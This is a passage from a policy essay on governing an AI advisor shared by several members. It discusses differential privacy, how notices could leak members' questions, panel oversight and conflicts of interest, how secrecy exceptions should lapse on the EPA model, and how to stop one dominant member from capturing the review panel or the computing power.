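AI companies have developed ways to study what people ask chatbots without exposing individual users, but these tools work poorly for a shared advisor. *Clio* (2024) describes a system that groups similar conversations and reports a group only if it contains enough different users. With ten members, hardly any group would be large enough. *Urania* (2025) gives a stronger guarantee, differential privacy. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026) explains how researchers used it to study requests to Google's Nano Banana image tool without looking at individual conversations.

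Differential privacy limits how much a published summary can depend on any single record. The usual definition, which *CLIOPATRA* (2026) sets out in a study of how to extract private information from such summaries, is

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Here M is the method that produces the summary, D and D′ are two sets of records that differ in one record, S is any set of possible summaries, and ε and δ are small numbers that set the strength of the guarantee. If δ is zero and ε is 1, one record can multiply a reader's odds by at most about 2.7. A neighbour that thought there was a 10% chance that A had asked about its radar could reach at most 23% after reading the summary. To reach 80%, which might justify a penalty, its odds would have to rise by a factor of 36. The guarantee therefore prevents the summary from exposing one member's question, which is what a deterrent notice is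 supposed to do.

The members could use these tools for general statistics about the advisor, but they need some other protection for the notices. Sending the notices weekly would hide the hour of each question. Members could also submit routine dummy questions to hide how many real ones they ask, though this would give everyone more notices to read and make a hostile one easier to miss. Neither measure hides a change in the subject a member asks about. A member that finds this intolerable will stop asking, which is a harm from the notices that the 20-month calculation does not include.

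### One leak, several layers

Adding layers does not help much against a leak of the full text. A thief who copies the panel's records gets past the embargo, the summary and the seal at the same time. If there were a one-in-four chance of such a theft on the first day, the battery company's expected loss under the design would rise from zero to 13.5, plus any loss from the notice.

Whoever receives information is usually free to pass it on, which Trask and colleagues call the copy problem. They say no technical tool can completely prevent this. A trusted overseer can reduce the number of copies, but someone must then oversee the overseer, which they call the recursive oversight problem. They think cryptography can ease it by letting auditors run specific tests on data they cannot read. For an advisor, software could search the sealed record for mentions of B's radar and report only whether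 it found any. The software could not tell a hostile question from an innocent one as well as a person who reads the whole exchange, so the panel would still need to read some answers, on isolated machines and preferably one at a time.

Panellists could also carry what they learn from one member to another. A chemist who has read four members' battery answers will still remember them if a fifth offers a job. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) mentions that AI companies may worry about information passing between them through shared auditors. Barring panellists from working for a member for some years afterwards would help, and in their paper on embedded assessments, Charnock and colleagues point to similar cooling-off periods in nuclear regulation, banking and auditing. But such bans also reduce the number of experts willing to serve.

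### When exceptions become routine

Exceptions could gradually turn the embargo into permanent secrecy, as secrecy orders can for patents. The same could happen under American chemical law, which lets a company extend secrecy by ten years any number of times if it shows a continuing need.

The first test began only recently, on 22 June 2026, when the earliest ten-year claims under the present rules started to expire. EPA (2026) announced that to extend a claim, a company must apply at least 30 days before it expires and give evidence that it still needs the secrecy. Otherwise the agency no longer has to protect the information and may publish it without further notice. An advisor's exceptions should lapse in the same way, but after six months rather than ten years.

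The EPA also publishes a monthly list of claims about to expire. It shows the case number, date and type of submission, but not the company's name, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *EPA Releases First List of Expiring TSCA CBI Claims*. A shared advisor's list should include the member's name, which the other members already know from the original notice, so that they could see if one member was renewing far more often than the others.

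Deadlines are only useful if the reviewers can keep up. The EPA is supposed to decide the claims it reviews within 90 days, yet it had 17,364 cases under review in April 2025, more than it had decided in almost nine years. If the panel had a similar backlog and answers stayed secret while claims were pending, a member could get years of extra secrecy just by applying. The members could prevent this by having the operator publish on the set date unless the panel has already granted the exception. If the panel fell behind, publication might then expose a grid that its owner had good reason to hide, so owners would need to be able to apply months ahead, and the panel should decide security cases first.

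### A panel under one member's control

The design depends on the panel, which reviews the most dangerous answers, reads the complaints, and grants the exceptions. A member that controlled the panel could get its own hostile questions past review and search the other members' secrets for signs of wrongdoing.

Requiring a two-thirds vote to appoint panellists may not prevent this. With its 52% share under Forethought's draft treaty, the United States could block any candidate it disliked. It might also be able to appoint candidates alone, because shares that companies buy carry no votes. If companies bought all of the 23% set aside for later members, only 77% of the equity would carry votes, and the United States would hold 67.5% of those votes, just over two-thirds. The draft does not settle whether to count votes this way. Also requiring the agreement of six of the nine founders would stop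 the United States from appointing panellists alone.

The members could rely less on voting to choose the panel. Each might nominate several experts and strike a few names from the combined list. The operator would then draw the panel by lot, with no more than one panellist from any country. Terms should be fixed and not renewable, so that no panellist has to please a member to keep the job. The members could also pay for the panel several years in advance.

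Even a well-chosen panel can do little if the dominant member also runs the machines. The draft treaty puts half of the project's computing power in the United States. The plan would let the leadership of every founding member use kill switches in the data centres, but a small country would hardly shut down the whole advisor over one suspicious exception. A milder safeguard would be to build the system so that it cannot deliver an answer until computers in several member countries have each stored an encrypted copy. This would prevent the dominant member from keeping its own questions out of the record, though it could still pressure the panel over what to open.
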